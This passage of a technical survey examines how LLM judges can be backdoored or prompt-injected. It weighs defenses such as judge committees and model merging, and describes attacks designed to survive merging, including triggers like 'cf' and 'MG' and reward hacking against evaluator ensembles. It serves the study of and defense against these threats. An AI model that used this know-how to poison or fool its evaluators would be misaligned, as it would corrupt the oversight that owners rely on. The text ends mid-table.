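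Tong and colleagues' unpoisoned pairwise judge preferred the attacker's weak answers 22.5% of the time. If five clean judges each did so independently at that rate, a majority would prefer the attacker's answer 7.9% of the time. If one of the five always votes for the attacker, the figure rises to 22.0%, because the attacker then needs only two of the other four votes. Clean judges that agree with each other more often would leave fewer close votes for the poisoned one to decide.

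### When the judges share their poison

How much a committee protects depends on how its members came to be poisoned. If each of three judges carries the backdoor independently with probability 0.1, the probability of a poisoned majority is

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

That is less than a third of the risk with one judge. If all three learned from the same data, they are either all poisoned or all clean, and the probability goes back up to 0.1.

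Most committees would fall between these cases. Suppose the judges share one source, which an attacker has poisoned with probability 0.05, and each judge also has a separate risk that brings its total risk of being poisoned to 0.1. The probability of a poisoned majority is then 0.058 with three judges and 0.051 with five. No number of judges can bring it below 0.05, the risk from the shared source.

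These figures assume that one attacker controls all the poisoned judges. If two unrelated attackers each poison one judge, using different triggers, neither controls a majority. But a single attacker who poisoned both judges with different triggers could still control both by putting both triggers in one answer.

The same poison can reach several judges through shared training examples or a shared base model. The Prometheus 2 judges were trained on the public Feedback Collection, and Tong and colleagues poisoned a copy of the same data. If every judge in a committee were fine-tuned on a poisoned copy, all of them would be exposed to the same attack, even if different organizations had trained them.

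Judges can also share poison through the model that labeled their data. Sun and colleagues trained their own judges on verdicts from other models, and note that labels from a single judge would carry its bias into the whole dataset. They therefore kept only the recordings on which strong judges were nearly unanimous, about 85% of the total. Under a unanimity rule, an attacker would have to poison every judge to get a bad example into the dataset, but only one to keep good examples out.

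### A simulation with corrupted scores

No published experiment seems to have put a backdoored judge on a committee with clean ones. The closest is a simulation by Acharya and colleagues, who collected scores from 13 open judges, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three datasets of rated answers and then replaced up to half of the scores with corrupted ones. The corrupted scores were zeros (which a grading system may record when it cannot read a judge's output), inverted scores (so that a poor answer scored high), random choices of the top or bottom of the scale, or values drawn from far outside it.

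The judges rated each answer on several attributes, so each judge's verdict is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Acharya and colleagues combined these points using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, instead of the average. If each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median.

When some scores were randomly extreme, the geometric median beat the mean by about 19% for the same amount of computing. With 30% of scores corrupted this way, a committee of three judges with 38 billion parameters in total outperformed a single judge with 675 billion parameters by a factor of 1.31. The geometric median had no such advantage when the errors were ordinary random noise, because the mean is then the best way to combine scores.

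The simulation corrupts scores at random. A backdoored judge instead inflates one candidate's scores and grades the others normally. In a committee of three with one backdoored judge, a third of the scores for the attacker's answers are corrupt, and none of the scores for other candidates are. An owner who estimated the error rate over all candidates together would get a misleadingly low number.

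### Committees against prompt injection

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested committees of unpoisoned judges against prompt injections. The five judges were Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus. Each graded 50 examples from each of four tasks. An attack counted as a success if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict.

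The simplest attack, basic injection, was just a command to give a score of 10. The most elaborate, adaptive search, used a genetic algorithm to improve the attack text based on the judge's responses. The committees took a majority vote on verdicts and the median of scores, and reached a decision only if at least 60% of members agreed. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Judges | Basic injection | Word bombardment | Contextual misdirection | Adaptive search |
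|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge (lowest to highest) | 29.8–66.7% | 25.3–55.5% | 38.5–67.7% | 42.9–73.8% |
| Three, same architecture | 38.5% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| Three, mixed | 29.3% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Five, mixed | 18.7% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| Seven, mixed | 12.4% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 19.3% |

Larger and more mixed committees did better against every attack. However, the committees are hard to match to the study's list of judges. Maloyan and Namiot list five judges but report results for a committee of seven. They also report results for a committee of three models with the same architecture, although only the two Gemma models on their list come from one family.

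The gain is also larger than voting should produce. Basic injection fooled the five judges 57.5%, 66.7%, 60.1%, 32.4% and 29.8% of the time. If these judges made up the committee of five and failed independently, the attack would fool at least three of them 49% of the time, but the committee's reported rate is 18.7%. The lowest possible rate with those five figures is 15.5%, which would require every attack to fool either exactly two judges or all five.

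The scoring rules may explain part of the gap. Four votes out of seven are only 57%, so the committee of seven needs five votes to decide. If undecided cases count as failed attacks, the committee looks stronger than it is, since the owner still has no verdict in those cases. The median can also hide an attack. If the scores are 1, 4, 5, 8 and 8 and the attack raises the 1 and both 8s by two points each, the median stays at 5. Diverse committees plausibly resist injection better, but the percentages need a replication that lists the members of each committee.

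### How often clean judges make the same mistakes

The case for using several judges goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote grows more accurate as voters are added, approaching certainty, if each voter is right more than half of the time and they err independently. Verga and colleagues applied the idea to language model judges in 2024 with a "jury" that averaged the scores of several smaller models from different families. It outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. They wanted better and cheaper grading, and did not study what happens when a juror fails badly.

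Kohli (2026) measured how independent such judges are in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers labeled 1,000 items from each of three language-understanding datasets. For two of the datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and a judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the majority label.

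On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, for k judges with average correlation ρ:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Five judges gave 1.96 effective votes, and at this correlation (ρ) no number of judges could give more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Changing the prompt for the whole panel did not help. The number of effective votes was 2.17 with new wording and 2.15 with the labels in reverse order, and it fell to 1.94 when the judges had to reason before answering.

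The majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% for the best single judge. An owner without human labels would not know which judge was best, so the comparison is a little unfair to the panel. Still, the panel fell far short of the accuracy Kohli estimates for independent votes, which is about 94% on the first dataset.

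Choosing judges from different developers lowered the correlation between their errors only modestly. The correlation was 0.437 for two OpenAI models and 0.435 for two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.389 across developers. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between two models from different developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anand, by contrast, found that judges from different families disagree more than twice as often as judges within one. Anand counted disagreements, while Kohli compared errors, but together the results suggest that judges from different developers disagree more without making many fewer mistakes in common.

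Kohli's judges were clean, so their shared mistakes don't show that they would share a backdoor. All nine may misread a sentence because they learned from similar text, yet only one may react to the trigger "cf". If one member is poisoned, the committee still has eight clean votes. But its nine votes may count for closer to two against prompt injection or a weakness that many clean judges share, such as the "Thought process:" opener.

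Sun and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in judges of computer-use agents. People had labeled 1,019 recordings of agents at work as successes or failures, and the judges had to do the same. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here pₒ is how often the judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa between the top judges was about 0.71. If two judges each called half of the recordings successes, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean they agreed 85.5% of the time. Kappa counts agreement on both correct and wrong verdicts, so it is not directly comparable with Kohli's 0.391.

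A majority vote of the three most accurate judges, each right about 89.6% of the time, beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 97% of the time, a gain of about seven points. Their errors also tended to be in the same direction, and across all the judges, accepting a failed run was three times as common as rejecting a successful one.

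For 99% of the recordings, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict, but the owner cannot tell from a vote which one.

### What averaging leaves behind

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why shared errors are so stubborn. Reward hacking happens when a model raises its score by exploiting a judge's mistakes instead of by giving better answers. In the simplest version of their theory, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus a shared error c, the same for all judges, and an individual error u that differs from judge to judge. For J judges, the variance of the error in their mean score and the expected disagreement between them (the variance of their scores around the mean) are

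$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathrm{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges reduces the individual part of the error but not the shared part. Disagreement between judges depends only on the individual part. If all five judges give an answer a 4, the answer may deserve a 4, or it may deserve a 2 and all five may have scored it two points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these cases from the scores alone. Doing so requires outside evidence, such as a human grade or a program's test results.

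In these terms, a backdoor in one judge is an individual error. Averaging dilutes it, and the judges will disagree about the attacker's answers. If every judge learned the same backdoor, the error is shared, so averaging does not reduce it and disagreement does not reveal it.

The theory also covers a model that writes K answers and submits the one the committee scores highest. If the committee's error has variance v, the expected overstatement from this selection, on top of any constant bias, is at most

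$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the limit is 0.83 points for 4 answers, 1.18 for 16 and 1.67 for 256. The limit rises with the number of answers, but each additional answer adds less. It assumes that errors on the submitted answers resemble those the owner measured beforehand. A planted trigger breaks this assumption because ordinary answers do not contain it, so the measured variance will not include its effect.

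Afrin and Shihab tested the theory on clean judges. They had a very small model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and compared all 31 possible committees from a pool of five judges. On the 120 held-out problems, the full committee's top-scored answer was right 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge's, on average. No rule for combining scores clearly beat the mean, which chose a right answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for taking the lowest score. The model got only 3% of its answers right, so these differences are small and uncertain.

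The lowest-score rule is worth studying as a defense against poisoned judges because an attacker would have to poison every judge on the committee to inflate a score, and the rule did no visible harm here. However, a single poisoned judge could reduce a competitor's final score to 1.

### Disagreement as an alarm

An owner can use disagreement among judges to look for a poisoned one, but flagging every disagreement would be useless. All nine judges gave the same label to only 319 of the 1,000 items in Kohli's main dataset, so this rule would have flagged the other 68%.

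Comparing scores by judge and candidate should work better. For each candidate model, the owner averages how far each judge's scores are from the committee's median. A generous judge will score above the median for every candidate. A backdoored judge will score near the median for the other candidates and, if the backdoor works as well as BadJudge's strongest one, about three points above it for the attacker's. A gap that large would be easy to detect over 80 answers.

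The comparison fails if most judges share the backdoor. With scores of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the median is 5 and the two clean judges look like the faulty ones. A unanimous verdict doesn't prove safety either. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Attackers can also cause disagreement on purpose. Maloyan and Namiot took some of their methods from "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", a Kaggle competition in which participants wrote short essays to make several judges give widely different scores. If every disagreement goes to a human reviewer, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers with such essays.

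### What extra judges cost

Each extra judge adds one model call per answer. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, judging the 1,019 recordings once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. At those rates, a million verdicts for training another model would cost about $98,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $44,000 with GPT-5.5.

Cheaper judges can lower the committee's accuracy. On the hardest recordings, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the best judge that cost less than $3 for the full set. If one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best judge alone. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's panel, removing that judge alone made the vote more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of Claude and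 GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

An owner worried about backdoors may accept that loss for the added protection. To limit the extra calls, the owner can use a second judge, from a different source, only when the first gives the score an attacker would want. If that score is a 5, and scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, this adds one call for every five answers. An attacker who knew the rule could train the backdoor to give a 4, so the owner should also check a random sample of the other scores. Model merging averages the judges' weights instead of their votes, so it needs only one call per answer.

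### Attacks that reach most of the committee

To beat a majority vote, an attacker has to affect most of the judges, which is possible by poisoning data that they all use. Tong and colleagues trained Mistral, Qwen and Llama judges on the same poisoned data and measured ASRs of 93.8%, 90.0% and 78.75%. They did not combine the judges, but if the failures were independent, at least two of the three would give a top score to 96% of the attacker's answers. A majority vote across the three architectures would then make the attack slightly more reliable than it was against any single judge.

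To defeat a panel of judges by prompt injection, an attacker needs one text that works on most of them. More than half of the injections that work on one open judge also work on another, but stronger models resist them better. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, 22 to 35% carried over from open models to GPT-4 or Claude, and 21 to 32% carried over between GPT-4 and Claude.

Even the lower rates leave a small committee vulnerable. Suppose an attack already fools one member and has an independent 30% chance of fooling each of the others. In a committee of three, it needs to fool at least one of the other two to win a majority, which happens 51% of the time. In a committee of five, it needs at least two of the other four, which happens 35% of the time. If the chance is 60% for each of the other judges, these figures rise to 84% and 82%, so adding open judges with the same weakness would barely help.

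An attacker who uses injection and can see the committee's verdicts can keep rewriting the text until it works on every judge, but one who plants a backdoor has to guess in advance which judges will be on the committee. The owner can make that guess harder by keeping the membership private and occasionally replacing judges with others trained on different data.

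## Merging a backdoored model with other models

Most of the evidence that merging removes backdoors comes from text classifiers and chat models. Tong and colleagues ran the one test on judges, and their merge worked for scores but only partly for comparisons.

### How averaging can dilute a backdoor

Before a judge writes a score, it computes a value for each possible score and usually writes the one with the highest value. The margin for a 5 is its value minus the highest value among the other scores, so the judge usually writes a 5 when the margin is positive. In a toy example with invented numbers, a clean judge has a margin of −2 on a poor answer. The backdoor adds 6 to the margin when the trigger is present, so the poisoned judge has a margin of +4 and writes a 5.

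Now average the poisoned judge with clean ones, and assume that the margins average along with the weights. With N models in total, the merged judge's margin on the triggered answer is

$$m_N=-2+\frac{6}{N}$$

With one clean partner (N = 2), the margin is +1 and the backdoor still fires. With two clean partners, the margin is 0. With three, it is −0.5, and the merged judge gives the answer a low score.

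Each additional model in the merge weakens the backdoor's effect slightly, but the verdict changes abruptly. A committee's mean score, by contrast, stays somewhat inflated no matter how many clean judges are added.

The number of clean partners needed also depends on how good the answer is. If an answer deserves a 4, a clean judge's margin for a 5 might be only −0.5, and the owner would need twelve clean partners to disable the backdoor. The attack is therefore easier for someone with a decent candidate model than for someone with a poor one.

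Margins average only approximately, because a language model's output is not a linear function of its weights. *From Parameters to Feature Space*, a 2026 paper on defenses for merging, provides some support for the assumption. It reports that averaging two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint produces internal features at each layer that are close to the average of the two models' features.

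### A backdoor as a direction in weight space

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, made the dilution argument measurable. They treat a model's weights as one long list of numbers, so that the difference between two models is a direction. The backdoor vector is the difference between a model fine-tuned with the poison and one fine-tuned without it:

$$\mathrm{BV}=\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

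They then added the vector to the clean model at different strengths. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same as the strength grew, while the ASR rose sharply. Merging moves the strength the other way. If all the clean partners had identical weights, averaging one backdoored model with N − 1 of them would give

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{clean}}+\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{BV}$$

The formula is a simplification, because real partner models differ from each other and the vector also includes random differences between two training runs. It fits the results well for a simple trigger, a fixed patch covering 1% of the picture, in CLIP image classifiers. In a merge of one backdoored model with nine clean ones trained for the same task, the patch worked 0.2% of the time on the image dataset CIFAR100 and 0.26% on another, ImageNet100. Accuracy on CIFAR100 was 89.73%, against 89.70%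 for a merge of only clean models.

The vectors of different backdoors can point in partly the same direction. Adding the vector of a second attack to a model raised the success rate of the first. The effect was strong when the attacks differed only in random seed or patch position, and weaker when they had different target classes or tasks. A defender who merges one poisoned model with another to dilute its backdoor may therefore strengthen it. Attackers on a leaderboard would all want the same verdict, a 5, which is the less favorable case for the defender.

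Pawlak and colleagues also tried to use this overlap for defense. The defender plants their own backdoor, with a plain white square as the trigger, computes its vector and subtracts it from the merged model. Against an attack built to survive merging, subtraction lowered the ASR from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet100 and from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR100, while reducing accuracy by less than half a point. Against their own strongest attack, it lowered the ASR on ImageNet100 only from 99.99% to 99.83%. None of the models in these experiments generated text, so subtracting a "cf" vector from a judge would be an extrapolation from these results.

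### Averaging text classifiers

Earlier, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) had proposed merging as a way to clean up backdoored text models in *Here's a Free Lunch*, testing mostly on BERT. They poisoned 20% of the training data with one of five triggers: inserted rare words such as "cf", the inserted sentence "I watched this movie", a fixed sentence structure, synonym substitutions, or ordinary words that the attacker had tied to the target label. Then they averaged the backdoored model with others in equal shares.

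These are the attack success rates on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences that the model labels positive or negative.

| Trigger | No defense | Merged with one clean model | Six-model merge | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
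| Ordinary words | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The six-model merge combined all five backdoored models with one clean model. Its clean accuracy was 93.0%, about the same as the backdoored models had before merging (91.9 to 92.8%).

Merging with one clean model left most of the backdoors working at least a third of the time, as the toy example would suggest. Merging with five models weakened the backdoors much more, even though four of the five had backdoors of their own. Leaving out the clean model made little difference: the backdoors worked 25.5% of the time on average without it and 23.1% with it. In these tests, the number of models added mattered more than whether they were clean, as long as the backdoored models had different triggers.

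The last column gives the base rate, which is the result for a model with no backdoor. For the ordinary-words trigger, the base rate is 41.4% and the merged model gets 47.5%, so merging has only about 6 points left to remove. The synonym trigger left the largest gap above the base rate, 10.5 points.

The same comparison changes the picture for the other datasets. The figures below are averages over the five triggers.

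| Dataset | No defense | Six-model merge | Clean model alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 4.7 points |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 8.1 points |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.7 points |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 11.1 points |

OLID has the highest attack success rate after merging, but much of that rate is unrelated to the backdoor. In one example from Arora and colleagues, the synonym attack changes a post calling someone a clown into one calling them a performer, which makes the attacker's label, "not offensive", close to correct. Merging still left a real weakness on OLID, especially to the inserted-sentence attack, which had a success rate of 55.3%, compared with 39.3% on the clean model. Measured by the excess over the clean model's rate, though, QNLI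 was the harder case.

DAN, a defense that separates poisoned inputs from clean ones by their internal representations, did better than merging on both OLID (27.2%) and QNLI (3.2%). Arora and colleagues point out that DAN assumes the defender knows how many inputs are poisoned. ONION did much worse than merging, leaving 81.5% on SST-2.

### When the partners match less well

A defender will rarely find models to merge with that were trained on exactly the same data. Arora and colleagues therefore merged the backdoored SST-2 models with clean models trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. Merging with only one clean model was unreliable, as the inserted sentence kept an ASR of 99.4% with one of the three and 23.9% with another. With all three, the ASRs were between 5.1% and 42.9%, close to those of the six-model merge, and clean accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points below that of the backdoored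 models.

They also downloaded eight sentiment models from Hugging Face without knowing how the uploaders had trained them. They merged the backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs, and the ASR dropped a good deal on average. This test is the closest to what a judge's owner would do in practice, though sentiment models built on BERT are much more common than judges built on any one base model.

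Training length had a clearer effect. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes over its data and the one clean model it was merged with had trained for three, the ASR after merging was 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations. Longer training usually moves a model further from its base, so its changes have more effect in an equal average. Arora and colleagues also tested 200 random merges of six models with mixed training lengths and found ASRs near the clean model's. They concluded that training length does not matter, which their results support for merges of six models but not for merges of two.

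The amount of poison made less difference. For the synonym trigger on SST-2, the ASR after merging was 26.8% when 1% of the data was poisoned and 32.0% when 20% was. Fisher merging and TIES, which are more elaborate methods, had average ASRs within half a point of that of plain averaging.

The defense also worked against RIPPLEs, an attack that alters weights directly. RIPPLEs poisons a pretrained model so that the backdoor survives the victim's fine-tuning on clean data. Merging the victim's model with the five backdoored models neutralized the backdoor.

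### Larger language models

Arora and colleagues repeated the classification tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. These models are about the size of BadJudge's judges, but they were still choosing between two labels. On SST-2, the merged Mistral model had an ASR of 5.0% for the rare-words trigger, 16.2% for the sentence-structure trigger and 38.5% for the ordinary-words trigger, all close to the BERT results or lower.

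Three further tests used instruction-following models, which are more like LLM judges. In each test, the researchers merged the backdoored model with a single clean one.

- A trigger phrase made the first model label texts positive. Merging cut the ASR from 92% to 18%, and a clean model scored 15%.
- The second produced a fixed harmful text when it saw its trigger. The rate fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, against 0% for a clean model.
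- The third tended to mention McDonald's in its answers. It did so 3.4% of the time before merging and 0.2% after.

Merging with one clean model was enough here, though it was not enough for BERT on SST-2. The fixed text may have been easier to stop because the model has to get every word right, and a weakened backdoor can fail at any word. A judge's backdoor only has to change one character, the score, which is more like the classifiers' task.

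In the second test, the equally averaged model's ordinary ability fell between that of the clean and backdoored models. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8, the backdoored one 50.0 and the merged one 55.5. On the easy questions of ARC, a school science test, the scores were 57.0, 45.3 and 53.0. The merged model was worse than the clean one on both, so an owner who already has a good clean model gains nothing by merging a backdoored one into it.

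### Lethe: training a clean partner

The owner may not find a suitable model to download and merge with. In *Lethe* (USENIX Security 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues propose training one. They assume the user hired an outside company to fine-tune a model, got back a backdoored one, and still has the original, trustworthy training data. Lethe has three steps.

1. The user takes the original pretrained model and fine-tunes it on about 10% of the clean data. This uses LoRA, so it needs little computing power.
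2. The user merges this clean model with the suspect one. The default is spherical interpolation, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. For two models that have stayed close to the same base, the two paths nearly coincide.
3. When the merged model runs, software picks out keywords from each input, looks them up in WordNet, a dictionary database, and adds the definitions to the prompt. The definitions are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

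The tests covered five open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and eight attacks. The table gives the ASR for some of the harder cases. In CBA, the backdoor activates only when several trigger words appear together. DTBA spreads its triggers over several turns of a conversation and makes the model give harmful answers.

| Model, attack and task | No defense | Definitions only | Merging only | Both | Clean accuracy, before → after both |
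|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, CBA, emotion labels | 100% | 98.2% | 12.9% | 3.1% | 91.3% → 93.0% |
| Llama-2, CBA, film reviews | 100% | 94.8% | 8.9% | 6.6% | 91.4% → 93.9% |
| Llama-2, DTBA, chat | 38.0% | 36.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 95.0% → 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), DTBA, chat | 75.0% | 65.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 74.0% → 85.0% |

Merging caused nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor's effect. The definitions hardly weakened a backdoor by themselves, but they helped on the emotion task after merging had weakened it. This fits the toy example, because a small additional change matters most when the margin is near zero.

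The definitions also lowered clean accuracy the most. Under an attack called AutoPoison, which had worked only 5% of the time, DeepSeek-R1's clean accuracy on chat was 93.0% before the defense, 92.0% with merging only, and 79.0% with both merging and definitions. Chen and colleagues reviewed 20 failures and found 5 where the software had picked a wrong definition, such as a sports term for the word "get". In a judge's prompt, irrelevant definitions could change what the judge rewards, and the added text could set off a backdoor triggered by length.

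Lethe had little effect on the clean accuracy of two models that were never poisoned, changing it from 92.4% to 92.7% in one and from 91.6% to 91.0% in the other. This is reassuring for an owner who does not know whether a model has a backdoor. Lethe also improved accuracy on some poisoned models. After attacks that edit a few weights, the backdoored Llama-2 labeled emotions correctly only 71 to 76% of the time, and Lethe raised this to between 82 and 84%. These gains are less impressive than they look, because the clean partner had trained on the task and probably supplied the missing skill.

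For Llama-2 under the CBA attack, training Lethe's clean partner model and merging it took 34 minutes, while fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean data took 227 minutes. Fine-tuning worked well against several other attacks but left CBA's success rate at 100%. Fine-tuning has to overwrite the backdoor, whereas Lethe's clean partner starts from a base model that never learned it.

The method needs trusted data. As a substitute, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,600 training examples from five samples. With these examples, the ASR after the defense was 6.7% and clean accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 3.1% and 92.9% with real data. They also tested an attacker who anticipates the merge by subtracting a clean model beforehand, which raised the ASR to 15.3%.

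Lethe's threat model fits a judge that an outside contractor trained on the owner's data, but not one trained on data that a dishonest annotator poisoned. In the second case, a random 10% of the data would contain the poison too, and the "clean" partner would learn the same backdoor.

### What averaging costs a clean model

Of the models studied in the merging literature, reward models are the most similar to judges, because they also score answers. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights. None of the models were poisoned. They aimed to reduce reward hacking with less computation than running all the models and averaging their scores. In a summarization task, a model trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

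That result measures the quality of the trained model's summaries, so it is only weak evidence of how often the averaged reward model picks the right answer. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, a 2024 paper, measured this more directly by merging pairs of reward models trained with different random seeds and scoring the merged models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. An ordinary reward model improved only marginally. A version that represents its uncertainty about each score and was trained by regression improved more, while a version trained to model the distribution of scores got worse. The paper suggests that merging adds noise to the weights, which some kinds of model tolerate better than others.

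The other models in a merge do not have to be reward models. *DogeRM* (2024) merged a reward model with models fine-tuned for mathematics and code, which improved its ranking of answers in those fields. The results depended on the weight given to each model, which the researchers varied in steps of 0.05. For defense, an owner would want to give the poisoned judge a small weight, but accuracy might be best with a large one.

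Averaging clean models therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and it sometimes improves it. These experiments merged models that performed the same task. Tong and colleagues merged two poisoned judges with different output formats, and the merged pairwise judge lost far more accuracy than one would expect from any of the clean merges above.

### Conditions for a safe merge

Besides access to the weights, merging requires models with the same base. Ramé and colleagues explain that when models share their pretraining, the straight line between their weights usually avoids regions of bad performance, and the average lies on that line. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) relaxes this requirement slightly by adapting the dimensions of Qwen models of different sizes so that they can be averaged. This worked for small shares of the second model, though the paper warns that the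 result depends on the pair and the task. It did not test safety, and a small share of a clean model would dilute a backdoor very little in any case.

The partners must not carry the same trigger. In the toy example, if k of the N models learned the same backdoor, the margin becomes

$$m=-2+\frac{6k}{N}$$

Merging two poisoned judges with two clean ones gives +1, the same as merging one with one, so the backdoor still fires. If every model learned the backdoor, adding more of them changes nothing. The simplest way to get models to merge, training the same judge several times with different random seeds, therefore doesn't work here. It helps with ordinary errors in reward models because each run makes somewhat different ones, but several runs on one poisoned dataset would all learn that "cf" means a 5. Committees whose members share training data have the same problem.

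Arora and colleagues add that partners should produce the same kind of output as the backdoored model. This is easy for sentiment classifiers but harder for judges, since one may score single answers while another compares pairs. The base model from before the judge's fine-tuning is always available as a partner. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 defense, Fine-mixing, mixes the backdoored weights with the pretrained ones, then fine-tunes the result on a little clean data. If the base model follows instructions, it can already grade to some extent when given a rubric. But it lacks the judge's special training, so mixing it in weakens the grading skill by the same factor as the backdoor, and the later fine-tuning has to restore that skill.

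Finally, if one model's weights have moved much further from the base than the others', its changes will dominate the average. An owner can check for this by measuring each model's distance from the base. A judge several times further away than the others should get a smaller share of the average, whether the cause is long training or an attacker who deliberately enlarged the backdoor.

### What may differ for a judge

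Classifiers like those of Arora and colleagues are right about 93% of the time on film reviews, so they probably have wide margins on most sentences. Tong and colleagues' unpoisoned pointwise judge matched its reference only 42.5% of the time. If that judge often gives a 3 and a 4 nearly equal probability, a small backdoor effect that remains after merging could change its score. A judge might then need to be merged with more models than a classifier with the same backdoor would.

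A two-label classifier's output is also either right or wrong, so results from classifiers cannot show whether merging leaves a judge's scores partly inflated. In BadJudge, pointwise scores were still inflated after merging under the minimal-access attack, but barely so under the strongest one.

Merging also changes the feedback that a judge writes before its score. The merged judge might write a fair critique and still give the score the trigger calls for, or it might write vaguer critiques that make all its scores less reliable. None of the classification tests could detect either problem, and in Lethe's chat tests, GPT-4o rated only whether answers were good and whether they were harmful.

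An owner who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, and so cannot tell when the merge has enough partners. The owner can measure only clean accuracy, which does not reveal an active backdoor. To estimate how many partners are needed, the owner could plant a known backdoor in a separate copy of the judge and merge that copy with more partners until the trigger stops working. The estimate would hold only if the unknown backdoor is no stronger than the planted one.

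## Backdoors designed to survive merging

The merging defense assumes that averaging a backdoored model with others leaves the backdoor too weak to change an answer, and that models which behave well separately will behave well once merged. Since 2024, researchers have built attacks that break each assumption. All of these attacks require control over the training of at least one of the merged models. No published attack seems to target a judge or a reward model, so the evidence comes from image classifiers and from language models doing other tasks.

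### Backdoors that averaging does not dilute

In the previous section's toy example, the backdoor added 6 to a clean judge's margin of −2, and three clean partners stopped it. If the backdoor added 20 instead, the margin would be

$$m_N=-2+\frac{20}{N}$$

and the backdoor would still fire in a merge of nine models. An attacker who expects a merge therefore wants a stronger backdoor, but a very strong one may spoil the model's ordinary answers, which the victim would notice.

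*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor designed for merging, in image classifiers based on CLIP. With only one malicious contributor, it succeeded more than 90% of the time after merging, while existing backdoors that worked well in a single model succeeded less than 20% of the time. It could also affect tasks for which the attacker had not contributed a model. In one illustration, the attacker supplies a model that recognizes everyday objects, and the merged model then mistakes a speed-limit sign for a stop sign, although someone else supplied the traffic-sign model.

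Part of that success may have little to do with the backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* repeats the attack on six merged image models and reports a 98.42% success rate on the target task, recognizing cars. But the separate car model, which the attacker did not control, already gave the attacker's answer for 79.31% of the triggered pictures. If that model was clean, as the setup implies, merging raised the trigger's success rate by only about 19 points over a clean model.

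*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the attack to language models. The attacker publishes one fine-tuned model and knows which base model the victim uses, but not the other models, the merging method or each model's share of the merge. In the main test, the victim merged the malicious model with two clean ones, all built on Llama-3-8B. The three models had learned to spot paraphrases, to judge whether a text answers a question and to detect hate speech. The trigger was the rare word "MG", and the attack succeeded if the merged model answered "merging", whatever the question. These are the results when the victim added up the models' weight changes, with 500 test inputs per task.

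| Attack | ASR after merging | Clean accuracy on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.8%, 84.6%, 85.8% |
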